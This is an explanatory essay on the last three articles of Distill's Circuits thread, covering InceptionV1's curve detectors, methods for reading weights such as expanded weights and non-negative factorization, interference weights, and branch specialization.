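# The last three articles of Distill's Circuits thread: Visualizing Weights, Branch Specialization and Weight Banding

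## The Circuits thread before its last three articles

The Circuits thread is a series of nine articles that the online journal Distill published between March 2020 and April 2021. Its authors, most of whom worked at the AI company OpenAI, were trying to reverse engineer an image classifier, that is, to explain how the neural network's learned numbers turn the pixels of a photograph into a label such as "Siberian husky". After an opening essay, the early articles mostly concern particular kinds of neurons. The last three present methods for reading the connections between neurons and describe two patterns that extend over whole branches and layers. All three assume some knowledge of the network.

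### The network

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a convolutional network entered in a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network receives a photograph as a grid with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. Each layer turns the grid it receives into a new one with a different set of numbers at each position. All the values of one kind across the grid make up a channel. The Circuits thread counts a channel as one neuron, because the network computes it with the same learned numbers, or weights, at every position. Counted this way, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, which is a large number but one that a group of people could hope to work through.

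The weights of a convolutional layer form an array with four dimensions: relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. The layer computes output channel k at position (i, j) as

output[i, j, k] = max(0, b[k] + Σ W[x, y, c, k] · input[i + x, j + y, c])

where the sum runs over a small window of relative positions (x, y) and over all input channels c, and b[k] is a learned constant. The max(0, …) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. It is a non-linearity: without one, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. A positive weight means that activity in the input channel at that relative position excites the output neuron, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. For one input neuron and one output neuron, all that remains of the array is a small grid, 25 numbers in the case of a 5x5 convolution.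 Much of the thread's evidence consists of pictures of such grids.

InceptionV1 begins with ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine blocks that each have four parallel branches. A branch is a sequence of layers that receives no input from the other branches in its block. One branch applies a 1x1 convolution, which mixes channels without combining positions. Two others use a 1x1 convolution to reduce the number of channels, then apply a larger convolution, 3x3 in one branch and 5x5 in the other. The fourth takes the maximum over a neighborhood of positions, then applies a 1x1 convolution. The block then stacks the channels from all four branches into one output.

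Reducing the number of channels before the 5x5 convolution saves a lot of computation. In the block called mixed3b in the thread, the 5x5 branch reduces the 256 channels from the previous block, mixed3a, to 32 before producing its own 96 output channels. This takes about 85,000 weights, while a direct 5x5 convolution would take about 614,000. The 5x5 branch is still a small part of each block, producing 96 of the 480 output channels in mixed3b and 32 of the 256 in mixed3a.

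After the last block the network has 1,024 channels on a 7x7 grid. Many earlier classifiers fed such a grid into a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every position. InceptionV1 instead replaces each channel with its average over the 49 positions. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) had proposed this method, called global average pooling, because fully connected layers are prone to overfit their training images, whereas an average has no weights to train. Averaging also removes spatial information, so shifting an object changes the result less. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, their network had an error rate of 10.41% with global average pooling and 11.59% with a fully connected layer. Adding dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, to the fully connected layer reduced its error rate to 10.88%. Szegedy and colleagues found that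 replacing fully connected layers with average pooling improved accuracy by about 0.6%.

The saving in weights was much larger. Connecting all 49 positions to 1,000 categories would have taken about 50 million weights, while all of InceptionV1 has about 7 million. But the final classifier has no direct information about where in the image a channel was active.

### Finding out what a neuron responds to

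A weight between two neurons means little to someone who does not know what the neurons respond to. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* therefore begins with the neurons and then turns to the weights that connect them. To understand the neurons, the thread relied heavily on feature visualization, a technique that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) had described in Distill in *Feature Visualization*. The technique starts from an image of random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the chosen neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it excited the neuron, whereas a photograph that excites the neuron can also contain things it does not respond to. Many of the photographs that most excite one curve-detecting neuron show clocks, for instance, but the neuron is responding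 to the curves in them.

Without constraints, the optimization tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that excite the neuron but resemble nothing in a real photograph. Researchers therefore penalize such noise, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at each step. Optimization also tends to give a single extreme example. For neuron 143 of layer mixed4a, a single visualization seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images together, with a term in the objective that pushed them to differ from one another. Fur was common to all of these images, some of which had no eyes. The neuron also fired for a real photograph of a spoon with a texture and color similar to the fur.

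Some neurons have no single description. The standard example is neuron 55 of layer mixed4e, which the 2017 article describes as responding to cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the thread's opening essay, lists cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A person has to interpret these images, and the two descriptions do not quite agree. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to read because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one connection stands for 25 relationships that nobody can consider separately.

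Olah and colleagues suspected that such neurons result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping combinations of neurons. Their evidence was a circuit that begins with a car-detecting neuron in mixed4c. The next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of having its own car detector. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, later layers can still recover which of the two was present, and the network needs fewer neurons. In 2020 superposition was a plausible conjecture supported by one well-described circuit.

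### Three claims and one worked example

*Zoom In* appeared on March 10, 2020. Distill wanted the articles that followed to be short pieces on individual circuits or small families of features, interspersed with comments from experts in adjacent fields. These articles were deliberately less finished than full Distill papers, and Distill asked readers to treat them as early, exploratory research. Contributors and readers talked in an open Slack channel, which had more than 600 members by January 2021. People could suggest articles there, and earlier authors in the thread decided which to include, with an uninvolved editor to settle disagreements.

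The opening essay bases the project on three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that people can understand them. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve, that a neuron or a weighted combination of neurons in one layer responds to. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim turned out to be badly wrong.

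Universality had the weakest support. The authors had seen curve detectors and a few other low-level features in several architectures, and in models trained on a different set of photographs, but they called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet compared models systematically.

Curve detectors best illustrate the thread's method. These are neurons in mixed3b that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own preferred orientation. Feature visualization reliably produces curves. Photographs that strongly excite a detector contain curves at the expected orientation, and so do the artificial drawings that excite it. Straight lines and sharp corners have much less effect. Gradually rotating a photograph that excites one detector causes that detector to stop firing and the detector for the next orientation to start.

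The authors then examined the weights connecting these neurons to simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Between an early detector and a later one of the same orientation, the 5x5 grid has positive weights along a curve and small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short arcs at the positions they would occupy in a longer curve. The weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the same path. These grids are approximate because the authors computed them by multiplying the weights of the 1x1 and 5x5 convolutions and ignoring the ReLU in between.

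Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account of the algorithm in *Curve Circuits* by using it to set the weights of a small network by hand. The network's neurons responded to curves much like the natural detectors over a range of radii and orientations. This seems considerably stronger evidence than images alone, because a mistaken account would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. However, the hand-built network leaves out many smaller weights whose role the authors did not understand. Curve detectors are also a favorable case, since curves are easy to draw and the neurons sit only a few layers from the pixels.

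### What was missing in early 2021

By the end of January 2021, the thread included a catalog of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 and close studies of a few families of them. It had no article on its methods for reading weights. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a study of fifteen neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, already used methods for reducing many weights to a few components and estimating connections across several layers, but explained them only in passing. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that the thread had been using such methods implicitly and that they had been secondary to the results. An outsider who wanted to repeat the work on another network had to piece the procedure together from several articles.

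Scale was a more basic problem. Ten curve detectors and fifteen high-low frequency detectors are a tiny part of a network of 10,000 neurons, and even a complete list of such circuits might reveal little about how the whole network is organized. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) compared the thread so far to studying "tiny little veins" in anatomy and asked whether neural networks have anything like organs. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) named small scale as one of the major limitations of circuits research. They were looking for what they called structural phenomena, patterns in features and weights that are larger than a single circuit. The thread reported three: equivariance, branch specialization and weight banding.

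Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) observed in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that many neurons are transformed copies of one another. A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in some set, so that transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output. Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts by design, so when the image shifts, the activations shift with it (ignoring complications such as pooling). Nobody designed InceptionV1 to be equivariant to rotations, but its ten curve detectors come close. Let f(x) be their ten activations at one position. Rotating the image by a tenth of a turn around that position moves each activation, roughly unchanged, to the next neuron in the family. The weights show the same symmetry, since the grid of weights between an early and a later curve detector rotates with the orientation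 of the pair.

Other families consist of one feature in different colors or sizes, or in mirror image, such as dog snouts that point left and right. The authors regarded equivariance as structural because a given type tends to be widespread in some layers and rare in others. Equivariance is useful because explaining one neuron in a family explains most of what the others do. However, researchers must first go through neurons to find the families, some families lack a member, and a neuron's connections may differ slightly from those of the others in its family.

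As a test, Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which half of the neurons were built to have 16 rotated copies, and looked at what formed in the layer corresponding to mixed3b. They found counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors, and counted this as a successful prediction. That seems fair, though they compared the detectors by eye, and the network, which they had not tuned, classified images very badly.

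Later researchers have studied learned equivariance more formally. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* proposes an improved measure of it and reports a correlation between equivariance to shifts and accuracy on ImageNet, the photographs on which InceptionV1 was also trained. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved that if a network's overall function is exactly equivariant and essentially determines the network's parameters, then some choice of parameters gives the same function and makes every layer equivariant too. InceptionV1 is not exactly equivariant to rotation, so the theorem does not explain its curve detectors, though it does make symmetry inside a network look less like a coincidence.

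The last three articles came out within about nine weeks. *Visualizing Weights* appeared on February 4, 2021. Chris Olah had written most of the text, and Chelsea Voss, the lead author, adapted it for publication. *Branch Specialization*, also with Voss as lead author, followed on April 5 and describes how similar features tend to gather in one branch. *Weight Banding*, with Michael Petrov as lead author, appeared on April 8 and concerns horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer.

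No further article followed. On July 2, 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year pause that "may be extended indefinitely". The editors, all volunteers, described burnout and said they no longer believed running a journal was the best way to support this kind of work. Existing threads could continue, and the Circuits page still has a notice that more articles are coming, but it lists only nine. Distill had announced three articles on curve detectors, for example, but published only two. The third was to compare curve detectors across models, so the claim of universality never got the systematic study that *Zoom In* had said it needed.

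## "Visualizing Weights": reading the connections between neurons

*Visualizing Weights* compares a trained network to a compiled computer program whose weights are the machine instructions, so anyone who wants to understand the program must eventually read the weights. Neuroscientists who map a brain usually learn only which neurons connect to which, while anyone with a copy of an artificial network can also see the sign and strength of every connection. Even so, in 2021 researchers rarely looked at individual weights beyond the first layer, whose inputs are the image's red, green and blue channels.

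"Visualizing Weights" describes three obstacles to reading the connections between neurons. Weights mean little without context, many neurons affect each other only through layers in between, and a network has far more weights than a person can inspect. The article presents good tools for supplying context and a useful but fallible approximation for indirect effects, but it only partly solves the problem of having too many weights.

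### Putting weights in context

"Visualizing Weights" places feature visualizations of the input and output neurons beside the small grid of weights that connects them. The diagram then shows what excites the input neuron, at which positions that neuron excites or inhibits the output neuron, and what the output neuron responds to. The article compares these images to the variable names that a reverse engineer makes up for the values in a program.

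A neuron in InceptionV1 can have hundreds of inputs. "Visualizing Weights" shows the grids for those with the largest weights side by side, a layout known as small multiples. For two families of neurons, it arranges the grids in a table, with the earlier family along one side and the later one along the other. The table for curve detectors makes the rotational symmetry of their weights easy to see.

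One can also divide the weights by position. At each position in its window, a neuron has one weight for every input channel, and these weights define a combination of input neurons. "Visualizing Weights" applies feature visualization to each combination. For a car-detecting neuron, this gives a grid of images with car windows above wheels, so a single picture shows roughly how the neuron combines the parts of a car. But the method gives only one image per position, so it misses cases where a position responds to several very different things.

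When a group of neurons draws on only a few kinds of input, a factorization can describe all of their weights at once. The authors favored one-sided non-negative matrix factorization, or one-sided NMF, which approximates the weights as

W[x, y, c, k] ≈ Σ S[x, y, k, r] · C[c, r], with every C[c, r] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over a small number of components r. C gives the share of each input neuron c in component r. S gives each output neuron k a spatial grid for that component, and may contain negative numbers. Ding, Li and Jordan (2010), in *Convex and semi-nonnegative matrix factorizations*, studied factorizations of this form, X = FGᵀ, in which only G must be non-negative and the data can have either sign. The constraint makes components easier to read, because each is a group of neurons added together and never one group minus another.

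The best example is a set of six high-low frequency detectors. Their inputs come from the layer conv2d2, which has 192 channels, through a 3x3 window, so there are 10,368 weights to explain. Two components approximate these weights with 492 numbers. One component consists of neurons that respond to fine detail and the other of neurons that respond to smooth areas, and each detector combines the two in its own spatial arrangement. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that, when tested with artificial patterns, the two components responded to a pattern's frequency but mostly not to its orientation. The network's design may have helped, since these connections pass through a narrow layer that already works much like a factorization. However, similar components also appear in other networks that lack this layer.

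A quick way to look over a layer is to reduce its input channels to three components and show them as red, green and blue. The colors reveal spatial patterns in the weights, though not what the weights do. One of these patterns, the horizontal stripes in the last layer, became the subject of *Weight Banding*.

A more recent experiment shows how weights can be misread without context. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), language models read the weights of small image classifiers. In one session, the model linked a green feature to output 4 and labeled that output "frog" because it assumed the network had been trained on CIFAR-10. The network had actually been trained on satellite images, and output 4 meant trees.

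### How far to trust the labels

If a feature visualization misrepresents a neuron, the weights in the diagram are still correct, but the reader will misunderstand them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that this can happen in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a feature visualization in progress, and sends the two along different paths. The visualizations of the last layer then showed whatever the researchers chose, such as the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

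That attack requires someone to tamper with the network. A test on the unmodified InceptionV1 is more worrying for the Circuits thread. Each neuron in the last layer stands for one category, so Geirhos and colleagues could compare the activations caused by photographs of a category with those caused by its feature visualization. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualization's activations were about as different from those of the category's photographs as the activations of other categories' photographs were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

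They also proved a limit on what such images can guarantee. Suppose someone knows only a neuron's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. Any rule that predicts the neuron's other activations from this information will be off by at least half the range on some input, for some neuron that fits the same information. Always guessing the midpoint of the range has a worst-case error no larger than that. Real neurons may be much more predictable than this worst case, but the result means that a visualization alone cannot establish what a neuron does.

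The thread's diagrams of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors seem fairly safe from this criticism, because these neurons sit only a few layers from the pixels and were also tested with photographs and artificial images. The criticism applies more strongly to automatically labeling many neurons with one image each, especially in later layers. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always alongside other methods such as real images. Brendel Group's *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* also found, in an experiment with human participants, that the images convey less causal understanding than researchers had thought.

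Two later methods try to fix the problem. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph instead of random noise, and penalizes changes to the network's early activations while it exaggerates whatever excites the neuron. The resulting images did well on a version of the Geirhos test, and followed the typical path of their category more closely than real photographs did. But each image explains the response to one photograph, so it is a poor substitute for a general label. The images can also mislead. For example, accentuating "school bus" in a picture of an iguana adds features that the network had not detected there. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead adjusts an image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs, with more weight on activations that matter to the neuron. People in its user study found the results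 easier to understand. But feature visualization originally appealed partly because it did not depend on photographs, and VITAL gives up some of that independence.

### Neurons that interact through other layers

Many interesting relationships span more than one layer. The authors describe these with expanded weights, which multiply the weights along each path between two neurons and add up the paths. If c is a neuron in one layer, j runs over the neurons in the next, and k is a neuron in the layer after that, the expanded weight is

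E[c, k] = Σ W₁[c, j] · W₂[j, k]

with the sum over j. In a convolutional network the windows combine as well, so two successive 3x3 windows give a 5x5 grid. In practice the authors replace every non-linearity with the closest linear function and have the software compute the gradient of the later neuron with respect to the earlier one. This saves them from having to find out how a particular program stores its weights. They routinely used expanded weights to skip the narrow layers inside branches, whose few neurons tend to be polysemantic.

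The neuron mixed3b 208 shows why expanded weights are useful. It responds to a black-and-white center, and its five strongest inputs from mixed3a all distinguish black and white from color. A reader could easily miss the combined effect of these inputs by looking at each connection separately. The expanded weights from conv2d2, one layer further back, show that together the inputs detect an absence of color in the center.

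Ignoring the non-linearities can also hide a connection completely. Suppose x feeds two ReLU units with weights +1 and −1, and both units feed y with weight +1. The expanded weight from x to y is (+1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) = 0, so x appears to have no effect. But the two units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and y is their sum, |x|.

The boundary detector mixed3b 345 works in much the same way. One high-low frequency detector responds when there is much more fine detail to the left of a vertical line than to the right, and its mirror image responds to the reverse. Both excite the boundary detector, since a change of texture in either direction suggests the edge of an object. The neuron conv2d2 89 strongly affects these high-low frequency detectors, yet its expanded weights to mixed3b 345 are close to zero. A small expanded weight is therefore weak evidence that two neurons are unrelated.

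"Visualizing Weights" mentions several possible remedies, including the largest gradient that any input can produce between two neurons and the gradient for one particular image. It leaves the details for a future article that never appeared in the thread.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, took a similar example-by-example approach to language models. These models are transformers. At each token (a word or word fragment), every layer reads from and adds to a shared vector called the residual stream. The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a set of rarely active features that together approximate what the model's neurons compute. The virtual weight between two features is the sum over all linear paths from one to the other. Like an expanded weight, it is a gradient computed without passing through the non-linearities. Multiplying it by the first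 feature's activation on a given prompt gives that feature's contribution to the second.

For that prompt, the contributions and an error term add up exactly to the second feature's input, so direct connections cannot cancel as mixed3b 345's do. But each explanation holds for only one prompt, and the features are an approximation. When the largest set of features replaced the neurons of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in about half of tested cases.

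### Which weights matter

Because there are so many connections, *Visualizing Weights* generally looks at the largest. It acknowledges that this leaves out a long tail of small weights whose importance is unknown. Factorization helps, but when applied to a boundary detector, it can put opposite high-low frequency detectors into the same component. The components also don't line up with the ReLUs, which act on individual neurons, and every neuron may need a different set of components.

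Polysemantic neurons make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that these neurons limited the usefulness of the original circuit methods in InceptionV1's later layers. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations as a few active features from a larger learned set, and researchers can then study connections between these features instead of between neurons.

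Better features do not remove the problem, however, because superposition affects weights too. Suppose a network has to pass five features through two neurons and then recover each one. It can give the features five directions at equal angles in a plane, an arrangement that small models learn in training. If the directions have length 1, the virtual weight from one feature to another is the cosine of the angle between them. Each feature has a weight of 1 to itself, about 0.31 to each of its two neighbors, and about −0.81 to each of the other two. Only the weights of 1 are useful. The others are interference weights, which exist because the features share dimensions, and those of −0.81 would rank high in any list sorted by magnitude.

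Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied larger versions of this setup. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights matched between two models trained from different random starting points, but the interference did not. In a harder version, with a more complicated circuit of 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. They presented this as an informal note and asked readers to have low confidence in it, but real language models show the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for naming games led to apparently unrelated features. In *Circuit Insights* (2025), the strongest connections of a feature for plant-dwelling insects included one for questions and FAQ pages.

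The most direct test so far is by Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and wrote out the roughly 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. They measured how much a weight changed the model's output, which they called its effectiveness, and whether removing it made the predictions worse or better on average.

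Helpful and harmful weights turned up at every size. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favored "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight is pure interference, and it was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and easy to interpret.

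Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of the weights and raise the prediction loss by only 0.01 nats per token, from a total of about 3.4. Removing 85% raised it by a little under 0.1. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more. This suggests that the concern about small weights in the Circuits thread was justified, and that it should perhaps have extended to large ones. Even good pruning left tens of millions of weights for a one-layer model, more than the model's own parameter count. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would help more than a better way of ranking weights.

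A correction that needs less computation is to give more weight to connections between features that are often active together. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried this on vision transformers, which process images as a sequence of patches. For each of 50 image categories, they disabled the ten features with the strongest connections. In CLIP, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when they ranked connections by raw weight, and to 0.22 when they also took joint activity into account. Two other models showed smaller differences in the same direction. Interference therefore affects vision models as well as language models. The correction has its own bias, because it can rank a tiny weight highly just because the two features often occur together. Ameisen and colleagues also found that it handles inhibition poorly.

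In InceptionV1, training can directly set a weight between neurons in adjacent layers, whereas the virtual weights in these models are products that training adjusts only indirectly. Expanded weights are also products, so they probably contain more interference than weights between adjacent layers, especially where the path runs through a narrow layer. Convolutional weights also have a spatial layout, and a clean curve in a 5x5 grid seems unlikely to be noise, while a virtual weight in a language model is a single number with no such pattern to check. For curve detectors, the hand-built network provides further evidence. For most other neurons in InceptionV1, the article does not measure how removing a weight would affect the network's accuracy, so the practice of reading the largest weights rests mainly on how sensible the results look.

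### Training networks with fewer connections

*Visualizing Weights* suggested that sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, might get rid of the long tail. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall prediction loss.

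The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head, which moves information between positions, copies the quote type to the end of the string. The main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so the researchers thought someone could find this circuit from the weights alone. They were less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose components have hundreds of connections. Even so, they understood it well enough to correctly predict that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets.

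At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it less capable, and a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. Some concepts in their sparse models were also still spread over several nodes.

The idea that sparse networks could teach us about ordinary ones was speculative in 2021, and the evidence for it is still thin. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote where a double one belonged. A second test, on the punctuation at the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect. Turner and colleagues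 also cite a replication by Drori, who found that sparse circuits can be small and readable and still misrepresent what the model computes.

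## "Branch Specialization": similar features gathering in one branch

Swapping two neurons in an ordinary layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output, because the next layer receives input from all of them. In a branched layer, it matters which branch a neuron is in, because it gets no input from the other branches until they rejoin. *Branch Specialization* reports that neurons of the same type tend to end up in the same branch, and that the same groupings recur in different networks.

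### AlexNet's two halves

The earliest known case was a side effect of limited hardware. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced AlexNet, the image classifier that did most to make deep learning popular, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one of their graphics processors (GPUs), so they put half of the neurons on each of two GPUs and let the GPUs communicate only at certain layers. The first layer has 48 filters on each GPU. The second layer receives input only from first-layer neurons on the same GPU, and the third layer receives input from both GPUs.

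After training, the filters on one GPU largely ignored color. Most were Gabor filters, which respond to stripes or edges of a particular width and orientation. The filters on the other GPU mostly responded to blobs of color. Krizhevsky and colleagues saw this division in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, though which GPU had the color filters varied between runs.

This is unusually clean evidence because the two halves have the same number of filters of the same size, so nothing in the design favors color on one side. Voss and colleagues used feature visualization to show that the division continues in the second layer. They also found it when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first few layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. AlexNet's fourth and fifth layers are also split,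 but there the researchers saw only dozens of small clusters and could not be confident that the pattern was more than noise.

### Counting neurons in InceptionV1

The numerical evidence comes from InceptionV1, whose 5x5 branches are small enough that a concentration of similar features is easy to notice. All 9 neurons in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from color are in the 5x5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In the next block, mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons are in the 5x5 branch, which has 96 of 480. That branch also has disproportionately many detectors for boundaries, eyes and fur, many of which use the same simpler parts as the curve detectors. In mixed4a the 5x5 branch seemed to specialize in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but "Branch Specialization" could not give counts without a full catalog of that layer.

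If each neuron's place in the layer were random, the chance of finding all 9 in the small branch of mixed3a would be

C(32, 9) / C(256, 9) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the curve-related neurons in mixed3b, it would be

C(96, 30) / C(480, 30) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³

Voss and colleagues give looser bounds of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²⁰. They chose these groups after looking at the layers, which makes a striking result easier to find, but the probabilities are low enough to allow for that. Even if there were a million other groupings to pick from, the probability for mixed3a would rise only to about 1 in 400.

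Random placement is therefore not a serious explanation, but the calculation does not identify the cause. The 5x5 branches are the smallest of the branches with large filters, and they also have the largest filters, so either difference could be the cause. A curve detector has to combine evidence along an arc, so it may simply need a wide window.

"Branch Specialization" acknowledges that filter size might explain the grouping, but points out that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent, work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. If filter size explained everything, some curves should appear in the 5x5 branch of mixed3a and some color detectors in the 5x5 branch of mixed3b, but none do. This is a reasonable argument that filter size is not the only cause, but it doesn't rule out that filter size decides which branch gets the curves once a layer needs large ones. The article doesn't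 report a more direct test, such as training InceptionV1 with filters of equal size in every branch, or with the sizes swapped. AlexNet is better evidence that branches can specialize without any difference in filter size.

### A feedback loop in training

*Branch Specialization* offers an intuition for why similar features gather in one branch. Suppose that by chance the early part of a branch contains slightly more color features than the other branches do. Neurons later in the branch can then reduce the network's error most easily by using color. Once they do, training favors still more color features in the early part, and the cycle repeats. The article also explains the grouping in terms of communication. If a network has to consist of pieces that exchange little information, it makes sense to keep similar features together, because they probably need the same inputs.

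InceptionV1's design fits the second version well. All input to the 5x5 filters of mixed3b first passes through 32 channels. Thirty curve-related neurons in that branch can share channels that carry lines and short arcs, while a single curve detector in another branch would need its own channels.

The article does not test the loop by following a network through training. Later theoretical work has studied a much simpler relative of it, in networks without non-linearities. Suppose two paths lead from an input to an output, and each multiplies the input by L weights in turn. All the weights within a path start equal. Let p be the product of a path's weights, which is how much of the feature that path carries. If training proceeds in very small steps, p grows at the rate

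dp/dt = L · e · p^(2 − 2/L)

where e is the remaining error, shared by both paths. With two layers the exponent is 1, so both paths grow by the same percentage and a 2-to-1 head start stays 2 to 1. With four layers the exponent is 1.5, and the stronger path pulls away. If the paths start at 0.02 and 0.01 and have to add up to 1, they end at about 0.94 and 0.06.

Experiments with such networks agree with this picture. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that impairing one path early in training makes the other path learn more of the feature, and that the effect is stronger in deeper networks.

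But the result depends on training with small steps. Kim and Lee (2026) proved in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* that solutions with a feature in a single path are sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the error steeply. Spreading the feature over several paths makes the minimum flatter. When training takes large steps, one path dominates at first, as the small-step theory predicts, and then oscillations in the weights spread the feature out again.

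None of this settles the question for real image classifiers. AlexNet's separate halves rejoin after only two layers, and at that depth the simple model has no runaway winner. Each feature also develops independently in that model, so it can explain why one path would take over a feature, but not why that path would also collect similar features, which is what Voss and colleagues wanted to explain.

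### Branches in networks that have none

By 2021 most image classifiers no longer had labeled branches like those of AlexNet and InceptionV1. Residual networks had become very common. In these, each block adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it, so after two blocks the total is

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

If f₁(x) makes little difference to what the second block computes, this is close to x + f₁(x) + f₂(x), where both blocks work side by side on the same input. Voss and colleagues therefore suggest treating residual blocks as branches, to some extent. They typically saw specialization among blocks in very deep networks such as ResNet-152, perhaps because a block's exact depth matters less there. The article gives no examples or counts to support this, so it is better read as an informal observation.

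"Branch Specialization" also makes the more ambitious claim that branches only bring out a structure that ordinary networks already have. The first layer of an unbranched network also contains Gabor filters and color filters. Perhaps each kind connects mainly to its own set of neurons in the second layer, with weak connections between the two sets, and a branched network puts one set in each branch.

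To test this, *Branch Specialization* takes the weights W between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, and computes a singular value decomposition (SVD) of their absolute values. The absolute values show how strongly each pair of neurons connects, regardless of whether the connection is excitatory or inhibitory. An SVD writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. Each pattern has a score for every input neuron and every output neuron (the singular vectors) and is scaled by a singular value. Unlike the non-negative factorization in *Visualizing Weights*, an SVD allows negative scores.

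Suppose four input and four output neurons form two groups, with weights of 3 within a group and 1 between groups. The rows of |W| are then (3, 3, 1, 1), (3, 3, 1, 1), (1, 1, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 3, 3). The largest singular value is 8, and its singular vectors give every neuron the same score, which reflects only that all the weights are positive. The second largest is 4, and its vectors separate the groups by giving one positive scores and the other negative scores. Subtracting the average weight of 2 from every entry removes the uniform pattern, so the pattern that separates the groups then has the largest singular value.

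In InceptionV1, the leading singular vector separated color filters from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to reflect frequency, or how fine a pattern a filter responds to. "Branch Specialization" labels the two "color?" and "frequency?". A copy of the network trained on Places gave similar results.

The interpretation of this result depends on whether the average was subtracted. "Branch Specialization" does not mention this step, but its list of contributions refers to "weight PCA experiments", and principal component analysis normally includes it. Without it, the leading vector of a matrix with no negative entries cannot mix positive and negative scores, so it would mostly rank neurons by the overall strength of their connections. Color filters and Gabor filters could still separate in such a ranking if one kind had stronger connections in general, but that would be weak evidence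 of two separate groups. Even with the average subtracted, a leading pattern can reflect a gradual change from one type of neuron to another rather than separate groups.

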